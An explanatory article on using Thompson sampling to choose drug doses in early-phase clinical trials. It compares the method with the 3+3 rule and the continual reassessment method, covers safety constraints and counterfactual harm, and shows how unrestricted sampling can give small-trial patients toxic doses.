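# Thompson sampling for dose selection in healthcare, and the exploration risks it raises for patients

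## Thompson sampling and the search for a dose

Thompson sampling is a method for choosing repeatedly among options when nobody yet knows which is best. Each choice is random, and an option's chance of being chosen equals the probability, given the results so far, that it is the best one. In medicine, the options can be different treatments or different doses of one drug, and the results are the patients' outcomes. The method's attraction is that doctors learn about the doses while they treat people. However, some patients receive a dose partly because investigators know little about it, and that dose may prove too toxic or too weak.

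### Why the search takes place in people

Researchers cannot determine the right dose of a new drug from laboratory results. Animal studies suggest a starting range, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns in *Step 3*, a guide for patients, that such work is no substitute for studying how the drug interacts with the human body. The first human study, a phase I trial, takes 20 to 100 people and lasts several months, mainly to find out how much of the drug the body can tolerate. Healthy volunteers often take part, though cancer drugs go to patients from the start. Phase II trials enrol up to several hundred people with the disease to look for signs that the drug works and to collect more data on side effects. Phase III trials, with 300 to 3,000 people, test whether the drug offers a benefit, usually by comparing it with an existing treatment.

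Researchers look for the right dose mostly in early-phase trials. *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials* (Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere, 2019) describes phase I trials as searches for the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), the dose whose toxicity probability is closest to a preset target, and phase II dose-finding trials as searches for the lowest dose that works well enough. Phase I/II trials measure toxicity and efficacy together. They suit drugs whose benefit levels off as the dose rises, because the highest tolerable dose of such a drug may cause more side effects than a lower dose without working any better.

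A trial typically has between three and ten possible dose levels. Aziz and colleagues explain that cancer researchers cannot compare them in phase I by randomising a large group of patients across all the doses. Patients on doses above the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) would suffer very high toxicity, those on the lowest doses would get an ineffective treatment, and few patients are available. Investigators therefore treat a few patients at a time and use the results to choose the dose for the next few.

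### Two established ways of climbing the doses

The most common procedure in cancer trials is the 3+3 rule. Investigators give three patients the starting dose and watch for a dose-limiting toxicity, a side effect serious enough to count against raising the dose, typically during the first 28 days. If none of the three has one, the next three patients get the next dose up. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the dose is raised only if none of them has a dose-limiting toxicity. Escalation stops once two patients at a dose have had one. *Protocol of a first-in-human clinical trial* describes a study of an antibody for colorectal cancer in which investigators then return to the last dose they considered safe. That trial defines the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) as a dose at which no more than one patient in six has a dose-limiting toxicity.

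The rule is easy to follow but rather noisy. A trial moves to a higher dose if none of the first three patients has a toxicity, or if exactly one does and none of the next three does. If a dose harms each patient with probability p, the chance of moving past it is (1−p)³ + 3p(1−p)²(1−p)³. At p = 0.5 this is 0.17, so about one trial in six would go on to a higher dose after testing one that harms half the people who take it. At p = 0.2 it is 0.71, so 29% of trials would stop at a dose that many oncologists would be willing to exceed.

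Investigators still like the 3+3 rule. *Dose Optimization of Targeted Therapies for Oncologic Indications* attributes this to its simple algorithm, yes-or-no outcome and short observation period. It also reports a reanalysis of 22 trials that used the rule, in which the continual reassessment method would have recommended the published maximum tolerated dose (MTD) only 55% of the time. This shows that the choice of method matters, but not which method was right, because nobody knows the true MTD in those trials. According to *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, a review of trials from 2020 to 2022, 74% used the 3+3 rule, down from 88% in an earlier review.

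The continual reassessment method (CRM) uses a fitted curve instead of counts to choose doses. Before the trial, the investigators fix the target toxicity probability and record a guess for the toxicity probability of every dose. After each patient or small group, they refit a dose–toxicity curve to the data so far from all doses. The next patients get the dose whose estimated toxicity probability is closest to the target. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* also describes a variant in which they get the highest dose whose estimated toxicity probability is below the target. The investigators repeat this process until the trial reaches its planned size.

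Suppose the initial guesses for the probability of toxicity at four doses are 0.05, 0.12, 0.25 and 0.40, and the target is 0.25, so the third dose looks right. In one common form of the curve, the data adjust a single exponent that applies to all four guesses. If some toxicities lower that exponent from 1 to 0.8, the estimates rise to about 0.09, 0.18, 0.33 and 0.48, and the second dose becomes the closest to the target. Side effects at one dose therefore change the estimates for every dose, including those no patient has taken. This makes good use of scarce data, but it also caused concern about the original method. *A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials* attributes the method's slow acceptance to the danger that inaccurate starting estimates could send patients to toxic doses. Later versions start at the lowest dose, and some forbid investigators to skip an untried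 dose.

### Prior, posterior and the Beta distribution

Thompson sampling uses Bayesian statistics to estimate how likely one option is to be better than another. Bayesian statistics describes an unknown quantity with a probability distribution, called the prior before the data come in and the posterior afterward.

When a treatment either works or fails, with an unknown success probability θ, the Beta distribution is a convenient prior for θ. It has two parameters, a and b, a density proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1−θ)ᵇ⁻¹, and a mean of a/(a+b). With a = b = 1 it is the uniform prior, under which every success probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Each success adds one to a, each failure adds one to b, and the updated distribution is again a Beta distribution.

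The width of the distribution matters as much as its mean. After 2 successes in 3 patients, a uniform prior becomes Beta(3,2), with mean 0.60 and standard deviation 0.20. After 200 successes in 300 patients, it becomes Beta(201,101), with mean 0.67 and standard deviation 0.03. The observed success rate is the same in both cases, but a true rate of 0.4 is plausible only in the first. The same arithmetic works for harm if one counts toxicities instead of successes.

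### Thompson's proposal

In 1933 William R. Thompson asked how to divide patients between two treatments while the evidence from the trial was still coming in. He proposed computing the posterior probability that the second treatment has the higher success rate, then giving the next patient that treatment with the same probability. Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026), in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, stress that Thompson's motive was ethical. He hoped for "a considerable saving of individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment".

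*Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes Thompson sampling as probably the first adaptive trial design of any kind. It was the origin of response-adaptive randomisation, the family of methods that change assignment probabilities as outcomes arrive. Researchers mostly ignored it for decades, several of them reinvented it, and it then became popular with internet companies for choosing advertisements and recommendations. Trial statisticians have argued about it since 1933 but seldom used it. *Machine learning applications in drug development* (Réda, Kaufmann and Delahaye-Duriez, 2019) notes that clinical trials motivated this class of algorithms, but that online content is now the only motive for developing new ones.

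### Two treatments and the seventh patient

Suppose that in a trial, treatment A has worked for 2 of 3 patients and treatment B for 1 of 3. With uniform priors, the posterior for A's success rate is Beta(3,2), with mean 0.6, and the posterior for B's is Beta(2,3), with mean 0.4.

The probability that A is the better treatment is 53/70, or about 0.76. This is the integral from 0 to 1 of the density of A's success rate at x, 12x²(1−x), multiplied by the probability that B's rate is below x, 6x² − 8x³ + 3x⁴. Under Thompson's rule, the seventh patient therefore gets A with probability 0.76 and B with probability 0.24.

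In practice, a computer can apply this rule without computing the integral. It draws one value at random from Beta(3,2) for A and one from Beta(2,3) for B, and the patient gets the treatment with the larger draw. If the draws are 0.41 for A and 0.52 for B, for example, the patient gets B. Each posterior is the distribution of a treatment's plausible success rates, so A's draw exceeds B's with the same probability that A is the better treatment, 76%. Sampling works just as well with ten options, or with a model too complicated to integrate by hand.

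Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, warn against the common misreading of drawing a simulated *outcome* for each treatment instead of a success rate. In this example, simulated outcomes would succeed with probability 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. If a coin toss settled ties, the seventh patient would get A with probability only 0.60. If those were the true success rates, that probability would stay at 0.60 however many patients the trial enrolled, whereas under the correct rule it would climb towards 1 as the posteriors narrowed.

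The seventh patient's result updates the probabilities. If the patient gets A and it works, A's posterior becomes Beta(4,2) and the probability that A is better rises to 0.83. If A fails, that probability drops to 0.64. The eighth patient then receives A with the updated probability.

### Exploration, exploitation and regret

Giving the seventh patient A is exploitation, because it uses the treatment that now looks best, while giving B is exploration. On current estimates the patient would do better on A, but three patients are very little evidence, and a result from B would help show whether the ranking is wrong. The distinction is less sharp than the terms suggest, since a patient on A also supplies data. With three patients on each treatment, one more result from A changes the comparison exactly as much as one more from B. Exploitation and exploration differ more clearly later, when most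 patients have had A and only a new result from B could change anyone's mind about which is better.

Regret is the total benefit lost so far because some patients did not get the best option. Suppose the true success rates are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Each patient on B then loses 0.2 of a success on average, so the three who have already had B bring the regret to 0.6. The amount the seventh patient adds depends on how the trial assigns treatments and on which treatment is really better.

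| Rule for the seventh patient | Chance of getting A | Expected regret if A is better by 0.2 | Expected regret if B is better by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Always the current favourite | 1.00 | 0 | 0.20 |

Equal randomisation is the traditional choice. With two treatments, half the patients get the worse one until the trial ends, however lopsided the results become. The share grows with more treatments, and Robertson and colleagues point out that if one of five options is best, four fifths of the patients miss it. The advantage of equal randomisation is that the groups stay the same size and are easy to compare. An adaptive trial may need more patients to detect the same difference, and a longer trial can expose more people to an inferior treatment, so adapting does not guarantee the benefit to patients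 that Thompson hoped for.

Always choosing the current favourite can leave doctors permanently giving the worse treatment, even though it looks kinder to the patient in front of them. Suppose A works half the time and B 70% of the time. Results from the first six patients happened to favour A, so everyone now gets A. Its estimate settles near 0.5, while B's stays at 0.4 because nobody receives B any more, so doctors never discover the error. Russo and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of this kind, each lasting 1,000 rounds, with three options that succeeded 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The favourite-only rule sometimes stuck with an inferior option, while Thompson sampling was choosing the best one by the last round in the vast majority of runs. Those runs were much longer than a phase I trial, which may end after 20 patients.

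Thompson sampling also explores selectively. In another example from the same tutorial, one option has 600 successes in 1,000 tries, a second has 400 in 1,000, and a third has 2 in 5. Thompson sampling picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The second option is almost certainly not the best. The third has a similar estimated success rate, but after only five tries it could still be better than the first. If these were treatments, about 18% of the next patients would get the third, even though the first has a better and much longer record.

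Investigators can adjust how much of this to accept. Sokolova and colleagues describe a generalisation, published by Thall and Wathen in 2007, that raises each option's probability of being best to a power τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Setting τ = 1 gives Thompson's rule, τ = 0 gives equal randomisation, and a very large τ assigns everyone to the option currently most likely to be best. With τ = 0.5, the seventh patient in the example would get A with probability 0.64.

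In these terms the CRM is a favourite-choosing method, because it always gives the next patient the dose that the fitted curve puts closest to the target. It should get stuck less easily than the rule in the example, because results at one dose also change the estimates for the others. Thompson sampling can use the same kind of curve, but it draws one at random from the posterior and gives the patient the dose that would be right if that curve were true.

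## Defining the right dose and the harm to be limited

Thompson sampling selects each dose with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best one, so the designers must define "best" before the first patient arrives. They must also decide separately which harms to rule out while the algorithm is learning, because a trial designed to find a sensible dose can still give patients dangerous ones along the way.

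### Four definitions of the right dose

If pₖ is the toxicity probability of dose k and φ the target toxicity, the formula for the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is:

MTD = argminₖ |pₖ − φ|

This target suits conventional chemotherapy. Aziz and colleagues explain that researchers commonly assume both the toxicity and the efficacy of such drugs rise with the dose. Under this assumption, the highest tolerable dose is also the most effective tolerable one, and the trial needs to measure only toxicity.

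Under the usual definition, the MTD can be more toxic than the target φ. If φ is 0.25 and two neighbouring doses have toxicity probabilities of 0.15 and 0.30, the MTD is the second, because 0.30 is closer to 0.25. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints*, instead count every dose above the target as unsafe. Designers who combine the usual definition with a strict ceiling at φ could therefore exclude the dose they are looking for.

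Many newer cancer drugs need a different dosing target, because their benefit can level off once they have saturated the receptors they act on, while toxicity keeps rising. The FDA adds in *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024) that some trials of such drugs never reach an MTD. Patients often take these drugs for months or years, so even mild but persistent diarrhoea can make them stop, and a trial designed to find the MTD may overlook such effects. The agency asks companies to seek a dosage that maximises benefit relative to risk, or that achieves the desired effect with the least toxicity, but an algorithm needs a more exact definition of the target.

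The minimal effective dose (MED) is one way to make it exact. If qₖ is the probability that dose k works,

MED = min{k : qₖ = the largest qⱼ among doses j with pⱼ ≤ φ}

The dose sought is the lowest one that achieves the greatest efficacy possible without exceeding the target toxicity. Aziz and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both use this definition. Elsewhere the same name often means the smallest dose that achieves an efficacy fixed in advance, so a protocol has to state which definition it uses.

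The table shows five hypothetical doses of a drug whose efficacy levels off at the third dose. The table's last two columns give a weighted score of benefit and safety.

| Dose | Toxicity probability | Efficacy probability | Score with w = 0.3 | Score with w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
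| 5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

If the target toxicity is 0.30, the MTD is dose 4. The MED is dose 3, which works just as well and causes ten fewer toxicities per 100 patients. But dose 3 is the MED only because the two doses tie exactly in efficacy. If dose 4 had an efficacy of 0.56, it would become the MED, and ten more patients in 100 would suffer a toxicity for one extra success. Aziz and colleagues use a model in which efficacy is exactly flat above some unknown dose. In a small trial, that model would probably treat such a slight rise as a plateau.

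A weighted score puts a price on this exchange:

score = w × efficacy + (1 − w) × safety

Kanrar, Li and colleagues (2025) use such a weight in a sampler for phase II trials in *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials*. They note that patients and doctors may accept greater risks for greater benefit in oncology, but want minimal side effects in dermatology. In the table, safety is the probability of having no toxicity. The best dose is dose 3 when w = 0.5 and dose 2 when w = 0.3, where avoiding a toxicity counts for about 2.3 times as much as a treatment success.

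The score suits treatments for which the designers can agree on how much added harm a given gain in efficacy justifies. However, it sets no upper limit on the rate of harm. If dose 5 had an efficacy of 0.90, it would have the highest score at w = 0.5, 0.73, despite harming 45% of the patients who took it.

For some treatments, too strong a response is as dangerous as too weak a one. Blood sodium, for example, should stay between 135 and 145 milliequivalents per litre, and blood pressure and blood glucose can also go wrong in both directions. Demirel, Celik and Tekin (2021), in *ESCADA*, write the goal as:

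minimise Σ |f(xₙ, dₙ) − y\*|, subject to y_min ≤ f(xₙ, dₙ) ≤ y_max for every n

Here f(x, d) is the level that dose d produces in a patient with characteristics x, y\* is the ideal level, and the sum runs over all doses given. This target suits electrolytes, blood-pressure drugs and insulin, and unlike the MTD, it includes a limit on harm.

### Why a definition is enough for Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling can use any of these targets, because after each draw from the posterior the computer only has to work out which dose would be the MTD, the MED or the best-scoring dose if the draw were true.

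Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) methods, the main alternative, try to maximise a value. They compute a confidence interval for the value of each option and choose the option whose interval has the highest upper end. This works well for efficacy, where more is better, but Aziz and colleagues point out that UCB has no natural version for the MTD. Suppose the target toxicity is 0.25, and the intervals for the toxicity of two doses run from 0.10 to 0.35 and from 0.20 to 0.45. Both intervals contain 0.25, so either dose could be exactly on target, and comparing the upper ends gives no reason to prefer one.

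Designers can make up a formula to score each outcome, such as minus the distance from the target, but their choice of formula affects the patients. Demirel and colleagues tried three formulas in 30 simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. All three gave the highest score when blood glucose was exactly on target, but the same UCB algorithm pushed glucose below the safe range after 26%, 29% or 6% of doses, depending on the formula. Thompson sampling, which needed no formula, did so after 1% of doses.

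Their own rule, designed for this problem, did better still, at 0.1%. It selects the dose whose estimated glucose is closest to the target, from among the doses whose confidence interval for glucose contains the target. Confidence bounds can therefore handle such targets too, but they need a rule designed for the purpose.

### Limiting average toxicity

Neither the MTD, the MED nor a weighted score protects the patients whom the trial treats while it is still searching. The loosest way to protect them is to limit toxicity on average. Shen and colleagues maximise the expected number of successful treatments among n patients, subject to

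P[(Y₁ + … + Yₙ)/n ≤ φ] ≥ 1 − δ

where Y is 1 for a patient who has a toxicity and 0 for one who does not, and δ is a small probability of failure, such as 0.05.

Suppose a trial has 20 patients and φ is 0.30. Ten patients take a dose with a toxicity probability of 0.10, and ten take one with a toxicity probability of 0.50. The expected average is exactly 0.30, even though half the patients faced a 50% chance of serious side effects. The algorithm can therefore give some patients doses with toxicity above φ if it gives others milder ones. The algorithm that Shen and colleagues propose begins by giving every dose once, including the most toxic.

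In small trials, the limit is also stricter than it looks. If all 20 patients took a dose with a toxicity probability of exactly 0.30, the observed rate would exceed 30% in 39% of trials by chance alone. To have a 95% probability of keeping the observed rate at or below 30%, the designers would need a dose with a toxicity probability of about 0.18.

Shen and colleagues also consider measuring the share of patients who get a dose above the target toxicity. That share is 50% in the two-dose example, so a limit on it would expose the problem. But this measure treats a dose with a toxicity probability of 0.31 the same as one with 0.90.

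### Limiting harm to each patient

A stricter approach applies the limit to every patient separately. The expected toxicity of each dose must be at or below the limit, so mild doses for some patients cannot offset harsh doses for others. Safe linear Thompson sampling, for example, uses this kind of limit. When toxicity is a yes-or-no outcome, its expected value is its probability, so the limit caps each patient's risk of toxicity.

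A limit on expected harm gives patients much weaker protection when outcomes are graded. Suppose doctors score each patient's side effects and consider any score above 10 unacceptable. A dose with an expected score of exactly 10 meets the limit, but if the scores vary symmetrically around their mean, half the patients who take that dose will score above 10. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, the expected score must be about 5.1 or lower to keep the share of patients scoring above 10 to 5%.

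Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, a paper from August 2026, therefore limit the outcome that each patient actually has. They require each patient's side-effect score to stay at or below a limit L with probability at least 1 − δ. In their model, a higher dose makes side effects both worse and less predictable. With the dose a scaled from 0 to 1, their rule permits it if

g(a) × (c + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ L

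Here g is a known curve that rises from 0 to 1 with the dose, c is the patient's expected score at the full dose, and κ is an upper bound on the spread of the noise. The term with κ is a safety margin that grows as δ shrinks.

When c = 8, κ = 2 and L = 10, a limit on the expected score permits the full dose. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 2, 16% of such patients will then score above 10. Under the new rule with δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.9, so g(a) can be at most 10/12.9, or 0.78. This margin is cautious because it has to cover every kind of noise that fits within the bound. With normal noise, fewer than 1% of patients would exceed the limit, although the rule tolerates 5%, so patients would get less of the drug than that tolerance allows.

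The algorithm has to learn c from the data. For each patient, it assumes the highest plausible values for side effects and benefit, and gives the largest permitted dose if that benefit is positive. Dragazis and Pacchiano prove that, with high probability, its regret is Õ(d√T), meaning it grows no faster than d√T apart from logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of patient characteristics and T the number of patients, so the average loss per patient shrinks roughly as d/√T. This regret compares the algorithm with the best doses that obey the same limit, so it excludes any benefit patients lose because the limit is strict.

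In tests with ten different limits, 0.02% of outcomes broke the limit each time. With an algorithm that limited only the expected cost, 13% to 24% did. That algorithm was not designed to control individual outcomes, so the gap mostly reflects the difference between the two kinds of limit.

Dragazis and Pacchiano used synthetic data and NASA records of ageing lithium-ion batteries, not patient data. In the battery data, current stood in for the dose, voltage change for the benefit and temperature for the harm. A doctor testing a new drug would know much less about g and κ than the algorithm assumes. The algorithm is also a UCB method, not Thompson sampling. The safety rule would still hold if Thompson sampling chose among the permitted doses, but the regret bound would need a new proof. Dragazis and Pacchiano leave Bayesian versions to future work.

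When toxicity is recorded only as yes or no, their limit adds nothing, because requiring a 70% chance of no toxicity is the same as capping the probability of toxicity at 30%. The limit becomes useful when a trial records how severe side effects are, which it would need to do to detect the milder ones that worry the FDA.

### Harm compared with another treatment

A patient can also do badly on a treatment without being worse off for having had it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a 20% death rate, so a limit on the death rate would allow both or neither. But only treatment 2 kills patients, including some who would have recovered without it. If it is equally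 likely to kill patients who would have recovered and patients who would not, those who would have recovered are half of the 20% it kills, or 10% of everyone treated.

Richens and colleagues define harm as the amount by which a patient's outcome falls short of what it would have been under a default treatment, or zero if it does not. They then subtract a multiple of the expected harm from the expected benefit. They applied this to a dose–response model for aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, with no drug as the default, so harm meant worse symptoms than without the drug. The model leaves out side effects. The most effective dose was 19.3 mg a day, and a heavy penalty on harm lowered the choice to 17.3 mg. Accepting a 2% smaller effect cut expected harm by 90%.

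Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, give an example with four patients who can have surgery or medication at each of two stages. Surgery has the higher total outcome at both stages, so a policy that maximises the total always operates and scores 30. Yet at each stage two of the four patients would have done better on medication, a harm rate of 1/2. If the doctors operate only at the first stage, the total drops to 29 and the average harm rate falls to 1/4. Li and colleagues build this trade into the objective by subtracting a penalty proportional to the harm rate:

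harm rate = P(outcome under the chosen treatment < outcome under the reference treatment)

The example lists both outcomes for every patient, but doctors see only one, so Li and colleagues must assume how strongly a patient's two outcomes are correlated to estimate the harm rate. Suppose surgery is better by 1 point on average, and outcomes under each treatment are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. If the two outcomes are independent, surgery harms 36% of patients. If their correlation is 0.9, it harms 13%, and if the correlation is perfect, it harms nobody. An ordinary trial would produce the same data in all three cases.

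Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations. They tested several on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, and their method cut the estimated harm rate from 27% to between 6.5% and 13%, depending on the correlation and the penalty. But the average outcome also fell, by 6% to 19%.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object to the whole approach. Trial data can only bound this kind of harm. In the fatal disease example, survival rates alone are compatible with any harm from 0 to 20% for either treatment. Doctors could narrow the range only if they could distinguish deaths caused by the drug from deaths caused by the disease.

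Their main objection is that comparisons between pairs of treatments can run in a circle. They imagine three options for latent tuberculosis:

- Without treatment, one sixth of patients die and the rest keep the latent infection.
- Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave half with extensively drug-resistant disease.
- Weak antibiotics cure one sixth without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant form.

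At least half the patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two thirds do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switched to the less harmful option at each comparison would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which are worse than no treatment.

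Dose-finding trials usually compare three or more doses, so the same circle could arise there. Measuring every dose against one fixed reference prevents this, but the ranking then depends on the reference. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo or standard care. When Thompson sampling assigns a patient an exploratory dose, the reference could also be the dose that currently looks best.

Sawant and Stensrud would instead give every outcome a numerical value and compare the treatments' averages, which can never rank the treatments in a circle. But if the six possible outcomes score 1 to 6 from worst to best, all three tuberculosis options average 3.5, so the averages don't distinguish the treatment that kills a fifth of its patients from the one that kills nobody.

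## How unrestricted Thompson sampling gives patients harmful doses

Unrestricted Thompson sampling picks doses without any limit on the harm they may cause. It can choose any dose for any patient, including a dose that nobody has ever taken.

### The simplest algorithm for doses

Aziz and colleagues call the simplest version Independent Thompson Sampling. Each dose has its own uniform prior for its toxicity probability, and results at one dose don't affect the estimate for any other. If Nₖ patients took dose k and Sₖ of them had a toxicity, the posterior for its toxicity probability is Beta(Sₖ + 1, Nₖ − Sₖ + 1). The computer draws one toxicity probability from each posterior, and the next patient gets the dose whose draw is closest to the target toxicity φ.

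Suppose there are six doses, the target toxicity probability φ is 0.30, and the draws from the lowest dose to the highest are 0.11, 0.64, 0.83, 0.42, 0.05 and 0.33. The patient gets the sixth dose because 0.33 is closest to the target. These draws make little pharmacological sense, since they imply that the fifth dose is far safer than the second, but the algorithm allows them.

When the trial ends, the investigators have to recommend one dose for the next phase. Aziz and colleagues warn against choosing it with one more Thompson sampling draw, because the draws are random in order to explore, and once the trial is over that randomness only adds error. If the posterior gives dose 3 a 60% probability of being the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), a final draw would select a different dose in 40% of such trials. Aziz and colleagues suggest recommending the dose whose observed toxicity rate is closest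 to the target, or the dose given to the most patients.

### From the lowest dose to the highest in one draw

Suppose the first three patients took the lowest of the six doses and none had a toxicity. The posterior for that dose is now Beta(1,4), with a mean of 0.20, while the other five doses still have their uniform priors.

A draw from a uniform prior lands farther than r from 0.30 with probability 1 − 2r if r is at most 0.3, and with probability 0.7 − r if r is between 0.3 and 0.7. The fourth patient gets the lowest dose again if all five of the other draws land farther from 0.30 than its own draw, x. The probability of this is the fifth power of the expression above, with r = |x − 0.30|, averaged over the Beta(1,4) density, 4(1−x)³:

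P(lowest dose) = ∫₀^0.3 4(1−x)³(0.4+2x)⁵ dx + ∫_0.3^0.6 4(1−x)³(1.6−2x)⁵ dx + ∫_0.6^1 4(1−x)³(1−x)⁵ dx

The three integrals are about 0.155, 0.085 and 0.0001, so the probability is 0.24. The algorithm has no information that distinguishes the other five doses, so they share the remaining 0.76 equally, at about 0.15 each.

Under the 3+3 rule, the fourth patient would get the second dose. Unrestricted Thompson sampling is as likely here to choose the sixth dose as the second, and in about one trial in seven the fourth patient would be the first person to take the highest dose. If the investigators treat patients in groups of three, as Aziz and colleagues do in their simulations, a single draw could assign three people to that dose at once.

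Even by the algorithm's own estimates, the fourth patient's expected risk of toxicity is well above the target of 0.30. The mean toxicity probability is 0.20 at the lowest dose and 0.50 at each untested dose, so the expected risk is 0.24 × 0.20 + 0.76 × 0.50, or 0.43. This happens because Thompson sampling uses only the probability that a dose is the best one, and ignores how bad the dose would be otherwise. An untested dose that might kill people has the same 0.15 chance of being chosen as one that might merely fail to work.

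Unrestricted Thompson sampling gives patients harmful doses partly because it uses a uniform prior. Sokolova and colleagues object that under such a prior a response rate of 95% is as likely as one of 50%, which contradicts most of what doctors know about drugs. Applied to toxicity, the prior makes an untested dose as likely to harm 95% of patients as 5%. Using a separate prior for each dose increases the risk. After three patients take the lowest dose without toxicity, the model still assigns a 20% probability that the highest dose is less toxic than the lowest.

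A bad result corrects the problem only slowly. Suppose the fourth patient gets the highest dose and has a toxicity. The posterior for that dose becomes Beta(2,1), and the chance that the fifth patient gets it falls only from 0.15 to 0.09. If the fifth patient does get it and also has a toxicity, the chance for the sixth is still 0.04. An oncologist would take the first toxicity as a warning about both the highest dose and the one just below it, but the algorithm raises the chance of giving the lower of the two from 0.152 to 0.162, because the highest dose now looks less likely to be the right one.

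A fitted dose–toxicity curve links the doses and removes much of this absurdity. But Aziz and colleagues caution that random draws are still likely to produce very high or very low doses.

### What the theorems promise

Independent Thompson Sampling does have a mathematical guarantee. If n is the number of patients in the trial, Aziz and colleagues prove that the expected number who get a wrong dose k satisfies

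E[Nₖ(n)] ≤ (1 + ε) × log(n) / kl(pₖ, dₖ\*) + C

Here log is the natural logarithm, ε can be any positive number, and C is a constant that depends on ε, the target and the true toxicity probabilities, but not on n. The number dₖ\* is the toxicity probability at which dose k would be exactly as good as the MTD. There are two such values, one on each side of the target, and dₖ\* is the one closer to pₖ. If the MTD has a toxicity probability of 0.25 and the target is 0.30, the two values are 0.25 and 0.35. The function kl measures how easily data can distinguish two toxicity probabilities:

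kl(x, y) = x log(x/y) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − y))

It is close to zero when x and y are close, so the bound is loosest for doses nearly as good as the MTD.

The proof separates three ways a patient can get a wrong dose k. The observed toxicity rate at dose k may be far from the true rate, the observed rate may be accurate but the random draw for dose k far from it, or both may be accurate but the draw for the maximum tolerated dose far from the target toxicity rate. In the second case, the expected number of patients who get dose k can grow like log(n), where n is the number of patients in the trial. In each of the other two cases, the expected number stays below a constant however large the trial is.

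A second theorem shows that no "uniformly efficient" design can do better in the long run. A design is uniformly efficient if the number of patients on each wrong dose grows more slowly than any positive power of n, whatever the true toxicity probabilities are. This excludes designs such as giving everyone dose 2, which works only if dose 2 is the MTD. For any uniformly efficient design, E[Nₖ(n)]/log(n) eventually reaches at least 1/kl(pₖ, dₖ\*). The theorem also assumes that the MTD's toxicity probability does not exactly equal the target.

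A uniformly efficient design has to work whatever the true toxicity probabilities are, even for drugs whose higher doses are safer than their lower ones. A design that assumes toxicity rises with the dose doesn't have to work for those drugs, so the theorem doesn't rule out its giving harmful doses to fewer patients. Aziz and colleagues cite a related problem in which the best design that makes this assumption concentrates on the doses around the MTD.

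### Why log(n) reassures little in a trial of 36 patients

A logarithm grows so slowly that the wrong doses eventually make up a negligible share of all doses given. The table shows the main term of the bound, log(n)/kl, for six hypothetical doses with a target of 0.30. It leaves out ε and the constant C.

| Dose | Toxicity probability | Main term, 36 patients | Main term, 1,000,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
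| 1 | 0.05 | 25 | 96 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 49 | 191 |
| 3 (MTD) | 0.25 | – | – |
| 4 | 0.40 | 665 | 2,565 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 76 | 293 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 8 | 32 |

With a million patients, the main terms for the wrong doses add up to about 3,200, or 0.3% of the total, which would be a very good result for an internet company choosing among six advertisements. With 36 patients, three of the five terms are larger than the whole trial, so they don't limit how many patients receive those doses. The term for dose 6 would allow eight patients, more than a fifth of the trial, to take a dose that harms four people in five. The constant adds to these figures, and Aziz and colleagues acknowledge that it can be large.

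They also derive a bound on the probability of recommending the wrong dose, which they call "not very informative". For the doses in the table, the bound's main term drops below 1 only once the trial has about 1,700 patients.

*Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) shows that regret in bandit problems, the mathematicians' name for this kind of repeated choice, goes through three phases. At first it grows almost in a straight line, because the algorithm has too little data to distinguish the options and chooses among them more or less uniformly. A transition follows as differences between the options become visible. Growth is logarithmic only in the last phase, when new data mostly confirm what earlier data showed.

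A trial that spreads 36 patients evenly over six doses gives each dose to six patients. A dose that harms half of those who take it will harm two or fewer of its six patients in 34% of trials, and will then look roughly on target or safer. A trial this small will probably end before the final phase begins. In simulations with 36 patients, Aziz and colleagues found that the independent version of Thompson sampling was usually not much better than choosing doses uniformly at random.

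The bound also applies to the average over many hypothetical trials, but each patient takes part in only one. Fan and Glynn (2021) prove in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* that algorithms with the best possible logarithmic rate for average regret have very bad runs surprisingly often. Up to a cutoff, the probability that regret exceeds a large value x falls only about as fast as 1/x. Their result is about maximising a reward, not finding an MTD, but something similar could plausibly happen with doses. If the first few patients on the right dose happen to have toxicities, an algorithm that explores as little as possible may take a very long time to return to that dose.

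*Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) raises a similar concern about trials that compare treatments. Thompson sampling gives more patients the better treatment on average, but it can make a trial more likely to give the worse treatment to more patients than equal randomisation would, especially when the treatments differ little.

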